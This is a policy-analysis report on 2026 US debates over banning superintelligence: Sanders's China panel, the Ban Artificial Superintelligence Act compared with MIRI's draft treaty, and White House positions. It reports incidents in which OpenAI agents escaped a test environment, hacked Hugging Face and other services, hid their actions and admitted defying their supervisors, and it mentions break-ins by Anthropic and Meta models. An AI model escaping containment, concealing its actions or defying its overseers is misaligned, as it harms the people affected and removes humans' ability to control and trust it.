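Sanders spent much of his opening speech on jobs, lonely teenagers, privacy and elections. He then warned that people could lose control of AI smarter than themselves, which he said could be "even more frightening", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He quoted researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, who had called artificial general intelligence "a potential successor species" in a tweet he later deleted. Sanders did not mention MIRI,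 its leaders or the book.

Sanders said that, given such warnings, one might have expected a pause in AI development and an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons "at the height of the Cold War", but neither had happened. As a senator, he said, he could say "unequivocally" that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

That was too strong. A few minutes earlier, Sanders had quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who had told an audience in the Senate within the previous week or so that AI companies did not know whether they could control what they were building. Schumer's 2023 forum had also devoted a session to the worst outcomes, and Bourgon attended it. Sanders made a more defensible claim at the end, when he said that he came to work each morning expecting to hear about the most important issues facing humanity, and did not.

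### What the Cold War comparison can support

Sanders returned to the Cold War later in the evening. He said Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had understood, despite their differences, that a nuclear war would be bad for both their countries. He said losing control of AI would likewise be bad for both China and the United States.

Tegmark turned this into an argument about incentives. The two leaders did not trust each other, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicidal and that the other knew it too. If security officials in both countries came to believe that the winner of a race to superintelligence would only be the first to lose control, he argued, neither country would want to win or let anyone else win. They would instead work on curing diseases and strengthening their economies and armies.

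The argument depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is uncontrollable. Everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did, but a government that thinks its own engineers can control superintelligence will want to build it. Tegmark more or less conceded this when he said that the incentives would align "once it becomes better known". Even then, each side would need to know that the other had stopped. Nobody on the panel discussed inspections or other verification, which takes up a large part of MIRI's draft and was central to the later Cold War treaties.

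Sanders was also vague about what a treaty would do. He spoke of using one to "regulate" AI, and the word "treaty" came up only in that passage. Krueger went further, complaining that Washington had never gone to Beijing to say that AI was out of hand and "we need to stop it". He put the risk of disaster above 50 percent if nobody acted, and expected superintelligence within perhaps five years and would be surprised if it took twenty.

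Tegmark's immediate proposal was ordinary regulation that would make AI developers meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug and car makers must. He joked that American law controlled sandwich shops more strictly than AI companies. His proposal would be a much larger change than anything the House roundtable had discussed, but MIRI would consider safety checks at the point of sale too late.

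Tegmark and Krueger held views close to MIRI's on the technical problem. Tegmark's research group had worked for years on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He had decided to leave the field because he thought companies were much closer to building something uncontrollable than anyone was to understanding it. Krueger recalled asking a workshop of such researchers who thought they had solved the problem, and no one raised a hand.

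### What Xue and Zeng offered

Zeng agreed with the warnings about extinction. He said "we should stop superintelligence" because there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep it safe and the world was not ready for it. He also argued that provably safe AI might be mathematically impossible, since Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that no complete and decidable foundation for mathematics exists. This inference is loose, because Turing's result means that no single method can settle such questions for every possible program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Zeng drew the modest conclusion that developers should make systems as safe as they can before moving on to stronger ones.

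Krueger compared humanity's prospects to those of the species people have driven extinct, while Zeng thought a superintelligence could become "super altruistic" if people treated other animals better and taught it to do the same. Zeng called AI a mirror of human society and said he was not against powerful AI. MIRI would strongly disagree with him about teaching AI altruism, since it doubts that developers can reliably teach a system any values.

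Xue called international efforts "fragmented" and blamed the speed of the technology, the rivalry between the major countries and uncertainty about the risks. He rejected the idea of a race between America and China, saying that companies everywhere were competing to make the best and safest model. He accepted that the two governments were rivals, but said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe" and suggested "safe zones" in which their scientists could work on safety standards, technology and protocols.

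Xue's account of China's own rules showed that he had little restriction in mind. He said officials try to work with companies, update the rules as the technology changes and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones acquire AI. MIRI's draft would instead deny advanced chips to any country outside the agreement.

Neither man proposed a treaty or any limit on what Chinese companies may train. Their proposals fit the early contacts that MIRI describes as steps toward an agreement, and Sanders soon made a request of similar scope. On 11 May, before President Trump met Xi Jinping, Sanders urged the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines" about dangerous behaviour, according to his office.

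### The objection that China cannot be trusted

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the panel before it began, accusing Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The *Washington Post*'s editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

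Conservative writers focused on who the Chinese guests were. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* described them as closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party and noted that Beijing funds Tsinghua. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, objected to taking lessons in ethics from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* also criticized Sanders as inconsistent, because he had warned that AI threatened privacy and democracy but invited no advocates for either.

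There is a serious argument behind the insults. Tegmark and Krueger could, without repercussions, tell a senator that their governments had failed. Xue and Zeng have much less freedom to criticise theirs, so their reassurance is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave under an agreement. In April the White House had warned that organisations based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns to copy the abilities of American models. A government that does this, or tolerates it, might well sign a safety agreement and keep training models in secret while American companies obeyed the law.

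Sanders was easier to criticise because he also supported a pause in US data centre construction, which would slow America whether or not China agreed to anything. The objection came from his own side too: in late March, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had called the moratorium "idiocy", arguing that China would move faster.

Like Mahnken's warning at the 2025 hearing, the objection is weaker against an agreement that binds both countries. Someone who distrusts Beijing could reasonably want the inspections in MIRI's draft. Whether those inspections would work is a harder and more useful dispute than the one over Sanders's guest list. But Sanders did not answer his critics this way, and he offered no plan for checking compliance that they could criticise.

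### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Sanders's political left. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed the event on their podcast with Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University. In Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing and spent most of the time on an imagined catastrophe.

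Maréchal thought this excused the industry. In her view, the companies' project is to make labour dispensable, and the danger comes from the people who build, sell and profit from the technology. She rejected the nuclear comparison because superintelligence does not exist, unlike nuclear weapons, which militaries have tested. She also objected that nobody talks about bombs as if they made decisions, whereas the panel had placed the risk in the AI itself, which drew attention away from its makers. She worried, too, that wealthy donors who fear extinction were paying for fellowships, think tanks and congressional campaigns, which gave progressives in Washington a motive to ally with them.

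The point about responsibility is good and applies well beyond this panel. When an AI system harms someone, a company has usually chosen to build it and connect it to something important. Politicians also have limited time, and a senator known for defending workers could spend his on laws that would help them this year.

Some of the criticism overlooked what the speakers said. Maréchal took Sanders to believe that AI was becoming conscious, but the panel's argument did not depend on that, and Zeng complained that companies were wrongly persuading people that AI was conscious. Sanders and Tegmark both blamed the companies at length, and MIRI's draft agreement places all its duties on people and governments, so the proposal hardly excuses AI's makers.

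Bender also objected that an AI treaty, unlike a nuclear weapons treaty, would have to control private companies. Scher of MIRI had listed the same difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to police private industry.

### How MIRI and other supporters responded

Responsible Statecraft, which favours a less confrontational American policy towards China, called Sanders the only prominent politician asking for serious international cooperation on the risk. Krueger praised his bravery at the event, and hoped afterwards that it would reach people on the left who still thought AI was all hype. Tegmark told Sanders of a new "Bernie-to-Bannon coalition" and said that about 95 percent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. That figure probably comes from FLI's poll, in which case it includes people who only wanted rules and any who were unsure.

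MIRI included a short entry on the forum, dated 30 April, in its June newsletter. It quoted Sanders's passage about the treaty and his closing appeal to "bring countries together", but left out the speakers and their proposals. MIRI claimed no credit for the event. The February briefing is the only documented link between MIRI and what Sanders said, and he could have learned the same things from Tegmark or Krueger.

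In the same quarter, MIRI's article in *The Hill* asked the United States to lead a global halt. This is a sensible request for readers in Washington, who can influence only their own government. It might also sound better than Sanders's panel to officials who agree with Bessent about who should set the standard, though they would like it less after reading MIRI's draft, which gives China a veto equal to America's.

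In June, MIRI asked its readers to contact their representatives about an international halt, citing press coverage of a statement by Anthropic rather than Sanders's forum. Anthropic had said it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. This was much less than a worldwide halt of indefinite length, but it let MIRI's supporters tell a sceptical congressional office that even a leading developer might want to stop. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was more direct, ending a public debate in which Soares took part by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

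### Thirty-five members write about Mythos

On 13 May, two weeks after the panel, 35 members of the House wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed 32 names when it first reported the letter. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led a group of 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats that included Ro Khanna, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi.

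Mythos prompted the letter, which the Office of Rep. Bob Latta (2026) published. Anthropic had reported that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched on 7 April. The members feared that AI could find flaws in software faster than defenders could repair them.

They made seven requests:

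- a plan for handling a flood of reported flaws
- a protected way to decide which widely used software matters most
- help for the owners of critical infrastructure in finding and fixing flaws
- rules for sharing dangerous findings
- a voluntary scheme for AI companies to give trusted defenders early access to their models
- a process for monitoring sudden jumps in AI ability
- a list of legal barriers that Congress might need to remove

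All seven are domestic. The members did not ask for talks with China or anyone else, and they mentioned China mainly as an adversary that would try to steal or copy American models.

The request about sudden jumps comes closest to MIRI's concerns. The members wanted agencies to notice when a model reached a new level of ability in cyberattacks, in helping with weapons of mass destruction, or in AI research, including developing its own successors. They warned that this last ability could shorten the time governments have to respond. Nathaniel Moran, who had asked Beall in June 2025 about AI doing its own research, was among the signatories. Governments would need something like this monitoring before they could use the off-switch MIRI wants.

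But the members wanted the results to help officials judge whether releasing a model would do more harm than good. The emergencies they listed to prepare for included theft of a model and a rival developing an equally dangerous one, but not a model acting against its own developer. The only compulsory power they raised was "involuntary patching", which software owners might have to accept when an attack was imminent. Their footnotes cite government documents, news reports, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, but not MIRI.

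## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act compared with MIRI's draft, September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. Sanders cited as a reason an attack in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The bill came much closer to MIRI's demand than Sherman's research grants or the moratorium on data centres had. But it would stop development only in the United States, and only for models trained with at least ten times the computing power that MIRI's draft allows. Most of the pause would end once a new federal department was ready to license the work.

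### The summer's incidents and warnings

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their actions and admitted to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also reached four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins of its own, and Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Sanders's office cited the three companies' incidents as the reason the law was necessary.

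Two warnings from inside the industry came within ten days after Sanders announced the bill. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI threatened human existence, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The argument over slowing frontier AI dominated American technology policy that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The warnings came too late to have prompted the bill, but people were probably paying more attention to it because of them by the time Sanders introduced it.

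The escapes explain the timing of Sanders's September proposal better than its content. On the day of his announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act in the House. According to Common Dreams, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, which is a natural response to agents that hack websites. Sanders went further because he was already worried about superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had helped brief him in February, and he had heard much the same warning from Max Tegmark, David Krueger and Zeng Yi at the Capitol in April. MIRI may have helped shape his response to the incidents, but so may any of the others.

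### From announcement to bill

Sanders and Casar had a one-page summary of the bill on 3 September but had not published its text. Some reports that day said they had introduced the bill, but they did not do so until three weeks later. In between, Sanders hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues and attended a conference on AI legislation in Washington. Republicans including Steve Bannon also attended the conference, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

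Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. It went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, two of whose subcommittees had held the April roundtable on beating China. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard lists Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, as an original sponsor. She wanted a pause, regulation and the ban at the top of her party's agenda "on day 1".

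Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Alex Sobel's British bill came a little earlier, so his claim to the first such bill in a G7 parliament still holds.

### What the bill would count as superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. The 3 September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covered any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

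According to the sponsors' release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, a system is covered if it exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Matching human performance is no longer enough, and neither is being able to undermine the government. An aggressive prosecutor might have applied the wording about undermining the government to a propaganda tool.

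Dropping the word "match" was probably the most important change. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI, a term that usually means AI that matches people across most tasks. Under the earlier wording, the government could have argued that Astra, which was already reaching customers, was an illegal superintelligence. The later wording would require the government to show that the model outperforms people in most domains.

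The sponsors' release does not specify which people a system has to outperform, which still leaves room for dispute. A model that outperforms the average adult on most written tasks may be far behind the best specialist in each field. Officials or judges would have to choose a standard, and their choice could determine whether existing models are legal. Antoine Guilmain had raised the same problem in Ottawa.

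MIRI's draft defines ASI only by its danger, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The bill's clause on disempowerment closely resembles this definition, and became closer to it when the sponsors added destruction. This is the best textual hint that someone on the drafting team had read MIRI's agreement, but it is a weak one, because "plan and execute" is a common phrase and anyone worried about extinction might define superintelligence by its ability to cause it.

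The bill deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. Casar's statement adds the ability to develop new AI in place of humans. The sponsors' release has no equivalent of MIRI's presumption that a developer who breaks the training limits is trying to build ASI.

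Accounts differ on what would happen to a system with these abilities. Roll Call reported that it would be banned, while *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) described self-modification as a warning sign for the government to watch. According to the sponsors' release, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the ability. The difference is large for deception, which existing models already show. For example, OpenAI's agents had just tried to hide an attack. A strict ban on deceptive systems could outlaw many models in use in 2026 that a monitoring requirement would allow.

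Sobel's bill also restricts "precursors", but in that bill the word means the resources used to build a superintelligence. The shared term is therefore not evidence that the same people drafted both bills.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause would start immediately and apply to "advanced" AI systems, which the bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. According to MIRI, about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Models already on the market could remain available.

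Read literally, the ban on modifying a system would also prevent useful repairs. A company that found its chatbot helping people attack hospitals could withdraw it, but could not train it to refuse. MIRI's draft is looser because it allows further training of existing models up to 10^23 operations. The department might write an exception for safety fixes, but the pause lasts until its rules are in place, so the exception would take effect only as the pause ended, when companies would need it less.

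The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Agencies seldom fill every post, so a strict reading of "fully staffed" could prolong the pause for years. The pace of hiring would depend mostly on the president, who nominates the department's leaders, and on Congress, which funds it. A president who wanted development to resume would have good reason to hire quickly and choose people who would write lenient rules. The sponsors want a board of scientists to advise the department, but the board would have no power to make decisions.

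Once the pause ended, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Malo Bourgon had asked the Senate for something similar in 2023, but licensing is a common idea in AI policy, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where the sponsors got it. The Trump administration took the opposite approach in Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

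The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. MIRI would find the second duty alarming because it would expect officials to act too late.

Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

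The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban it. Presidents can treat such policy clauses as advice, and President Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

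### The two texts side by side

| Provision | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | People and companies subject to US law | Every country that joins, starting with the United States and China, and everyone in its jurisdiction |
| Threshold | Pause at 10^25 operations or more; the secretary adjusts the number each year | Reports and approval from 10^22; ban above 10^24, with possible exceptions |
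| Duration | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced AI until the department has staff and rules | No end date; review conference every three years; withdrawal on 12 months' notice |
| Verification | Federal monitoring of frontier systems; plans before development and approval before release | On-site inspectors, declared chip clusters, tracking of new chips, challenge inspections and national intelligence |
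| Enforcement abroad | Diplomacy, coordination with allies and export controls | Refusal to sell chips, then sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or military force |
| Research limits | Restrictions on AI systems that can develop new AI; none on human researchers in the sponsors' release | Limits on human research into better general training methods, training across many sites and faster chips |
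| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | Each government punishes violations under its own law |

The largest difference is that the bill would have the United States stop first, regardless of what China did, and then try to persuade other countries, whereas MIRI's draft has the United States and China stop together and inspect each other. MIRI's drafters thought a unilateral pause like the bill's might last only around six months.

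The two texts also differ on whether frontier development resumes. The bill's pause leads to a licensing system under which companies could build more powerful models with the department's approval. Before a system was trained, officials would have to judge from the company's plans whether it would exceed people in most domains. If they wrongly approved one, they would learn of the mistake only when the forbidden system existed. MIRI thinks nobody can make that judgement reliably, so its draft has no point at which ordinary frontier development resumes. The sponsors might answer that a careful regulator could approve small steps and stop well short of the banned level, but that depends on AI abilities growing smoothly enough for the regulator to see when that level is near.

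In some ways the bill would still help carry out an agreement like MIRI's. MIRI's draft requires each country to set up or empower an agency to enforce the rules at home, and the Department of Artificial Intelligence could do that work. Both texts include export controls on chips, but MIRI's draft combines them with a register of the chips a country already has. The sponsors' release mentions no such register, and without one the government would depend heavily on companies to report how much computing power they used.

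### A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations

A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would use half the bill's threshold but five times MIRI's ceiling. MIRI's figures imply that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need about ten years to train it. With 640 chips, which would cost about $20 million at 2025 prices, training would take about three months at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient, so a company would need more time or more chips, but many firms could still afford the project.

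Under the bill, the company could start at once. Its model would not be an advanced AI system, so the pause would not apply, and the company would need no charter afterwards. It could fine-tune and release the model at any time. The law would apply to the model if it turned out to exceed people in most domains or to be capable of overthrowing them. It might also apply if the model showed one of the precursor characteristics, provided that those rules cover systems below the threshold. In either case, the government might find out only after training.

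If the company was in a member country, MIRI's draft would bar it from training the model unless the technical body allowed an exception for a specialised use such as medicine. The company would also struggle to train the model in secret. Its 640 chips would be 40 times the limit for an undeclared cluster, so they would have to be kept in a facility where inspectors check how they are used.

If the company had trained the model before the rules took effect, the bill would let it keep improving the model. MIRI's draft would let it keep using the model but would limit further training to 10^23 operations, or 2 percent of what the model had already used. DeepSeek-V3 is a real example.

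Better algorithms would widen the gap. MIRI's drafters use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, in about eight months a run of 5 × 10^24 operations would match what 10^25 achieves today, and the company would still have no obligations to the government. To address this, the sponsors would let the secretary adjust the threshold annually. To keep pace with the estimate, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to a third of its level each year, and would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in just over two years. The industry would fight each cut, and the first could not happen until a secretary had taken office.

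MIRI's draft would restrict research that improves algorithms. This is far more intrusive than the bill's approach and raises a First Amendment question that the courts have never settled. The bill largely avoids that question by regulating systems and companies. Even so, Scher and colleagues claimed only that their limits would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them in November 2025, when they were writing, and warned that advances in AI could weaken them.

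### Who endorsed the bill

Several current employees of AI companies signed statements of support, which the sponsors shared with the Associated Press. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that nobody should be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" and supported a ban "for the foreseeable future".

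Scholz's view of the danger is essentially the same as MIRI's. These endorsements carry some weight because the signatories know the technology and might face consequences at work for speaking openly. But they are a small part of a large workforce, and the companies did not endorse the bill.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, did not endorse the ban. He said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for "taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier, he had called in the *Washington Examiner* for Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the AI competition. He was closer than the bill to MIRI's position on the need for a verifiable agreement with China.

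### Whether MIRI had a part in it

The sponsors' summary, their release, and the Roll Call and Associated Press reports do not mention MIRI, Yudkowsky, Soares or their book. Sanders appealed to "scientists" in general. Brad Sherman's office, by contrast, had credited Soares and borrowed the book's title. The lack of a credit does not rule out private help, but MIRI's only documented contact with Sanders is the February briefing.

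The drafters also seem to have written the bill's threshold in the language of existing regulation. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" with a higher number. Published accounts of the bill mention none of MIRI's distinctive provisions, such as the ceiling of 10^24 operations, the limit of sixteen H100s or the council of two countries.

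The similar definitions and the February briefing make it possible that MIRI had some influence on the bill. But Sanders had many other sources for the same idea, and the Hugging Face attack was an obvious prompt, so the bill would very plausibly have existed without MIRI.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

On the day of the announcement, ITIF, the think tank whose founder had spoken at the April roundtable, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He thought a ban made no sense when policymakers were concerned about affordability.

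Casar told reporters on 23 September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Many specialised scientific models need much less computing power than the bill's threshold, and people could keep using the chatbots they already had. But the pause would apply to the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies also expect to use for research. If the next few models would bring large benefits, pausing them would be a real loss, and the sponsors' case depends on the danger being large enough to outweigh it.

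The objection that America would slow down while China carried on is harder to answer. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it leaves open what happens if Chinese companies continue.

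Sanders conceded that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation between the two countries, and said that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to sit down with a communist and "work out a nuclear treaty that protected humanity". Casar also made the Cold War comparison, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The comparison supports an agreement much better than it supports the bill's pause, since Reagan did not stop building missiles while he waited for Mikhail Gorbachev to agree. Both sides gave up weapons under the same treaty, and MIRI's draft would likewise bind both sides.

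Sanders's other comparison has the same difficulty. He said a driver heading for a cliff has to do more than ease off the accelerator: "You hit the brakes." A driver can survive by braking alone, but if superintelligence would kill everyone, as MIRI believes, Americans who stopped while a Chinese company carried on would be no safer in the end. The sponsors could fairly reply that the United States leads, so stopping its companies first would remove the most immediate danger and gain some time, and that Washington can hardly ask Beijing to accept limits it refuses to place on its own companies. Even so, Washington would still need an agreement before that time ran out.

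On the day the bill was introduced, Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the country urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He had declined to support Sanders's data centre moratorium in February, and Roll Call does not report him endorsing the ban. His proposal would have both countries accept obligations at the same time, and it includes inspections, the part of MIRI's plan that the bill covers least.

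There was also a dispute over whether the companies could restrain themselves. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted on 3 September that leading AI companies had promised to halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, but claimed that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month after disclosing new incidents. However, the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

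### The response of congressional leaders

The bill had little chance of passing in 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Congress had failed to agree even on much milder AI rules. Axios wrote that Sanders's efforts might "go nowhere", but that they showed he saw an audience for far more aggressive policy.

Sanders was looking beyond the vote. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The midterm elections were six weeks away, and possible Democratic presidential candidates were already competing on AI regulation. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before the bill came out. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

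Members of both chambers also tried to speed up other AI bills. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders earlier in September to fast-track pending oversight legislation, citing the agents that had escaped from controlled environments. Lau and colleagues report that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A single senator's objection is enough to stop such an attempt.

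While binding safeguards stalled in Congress, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The restriction would apply to only one company, so it was narrower than the Sanders–Casar pause, but Florida wanted a judge to impose it without waiting for Congress.

Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, would not rule out a special committee on AI when asked in October.

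## What the White House, China and the United Nations said, 2025–2026

In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should have "minimum guardrails". Trump then told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). MIRI's draft agreement starts with the US and Chinese governments, and this was the closest their presidents had come to a shared position on limits. The White House had not been willing to say as much before, and for most of 2025 and 2026 it had rejected international controls on AI outright.

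### The administration's case

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The administration's two main reasons for its policy were security and growth. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in AI could "reshape the global balance of power" and "spark entirely new industries", as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported. The plan also says that national security requires American dominance in these technologies to be "unquestioned and unchallenged", according to Chiang, a blogger who reproduces part of it. The administration planned to help companies innovate faster, build infrastructure for them, and lead other countries on AI policy and security.

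Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. MIRI published its draft treaty two months later. It proposed a technical body that would send inspectors into American data centres, a clear example of what Kratsios had rejected.

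At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios offered other countries an alternative to global governance. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls this alternative "real AI sovereignty". Allies would adopt advanced American systems and, presumably, decide for themselves how to govern them. The offer promoted American exports as well as a diplomatic position. It conflicts with MIRI's plan, under which countries inside the agreement would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it.

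Trump also reduced regulation at home. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he eliminated President Biden's AI policies when he returned to office, and in December 2025 he signed an order meant to protect companies from the cost of complying with differing state laws.

That fact sheet accompanied Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which deals directly with the most advanced models. The order lets companies choose to share frontier models with the government for review, and bars the government from turning this into compulsory licensing. Officials kept the framework's details confidential. On 9 September, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish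 the framework. They welcomed the administration's efforts on safety but objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

The groups were asking for the framework, not the tests themselves. There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a company could train a model to pass them. But without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials may ask a company to delay a release. Early access would help a government that later wanted to halt development, because officials would know what the companies had built, but a company that objected could decline to take part.

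The administration took the same voluntary approach on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court could enforce it.

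External auditors would be an improvement on companies checking themselves, because they could find problems that a company would prefer to hide. But none of the reported commitments limits how capable a model may become, and a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can withdraw. Greg Casar had objected to voluntary commitments for this reason six days earlier, when he and Sanders introduced their ban.

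### Trump's word for AI

Trump gave the fullest public statement of his position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" in AI, which he expected to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He added that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely.

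Trump used "it" to mean AI of every kind. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish radio report, explained that he had that day announced "superintelligence" as the new official word for AI. He later wrote online that the technology had been "poorly and inaccurately named" and that "SUPER INTELLIGENCE" was far more accurate, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. His officials adopted the term, and the next day Kratsios called the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence". He can only have meant the models that American companies were already building.

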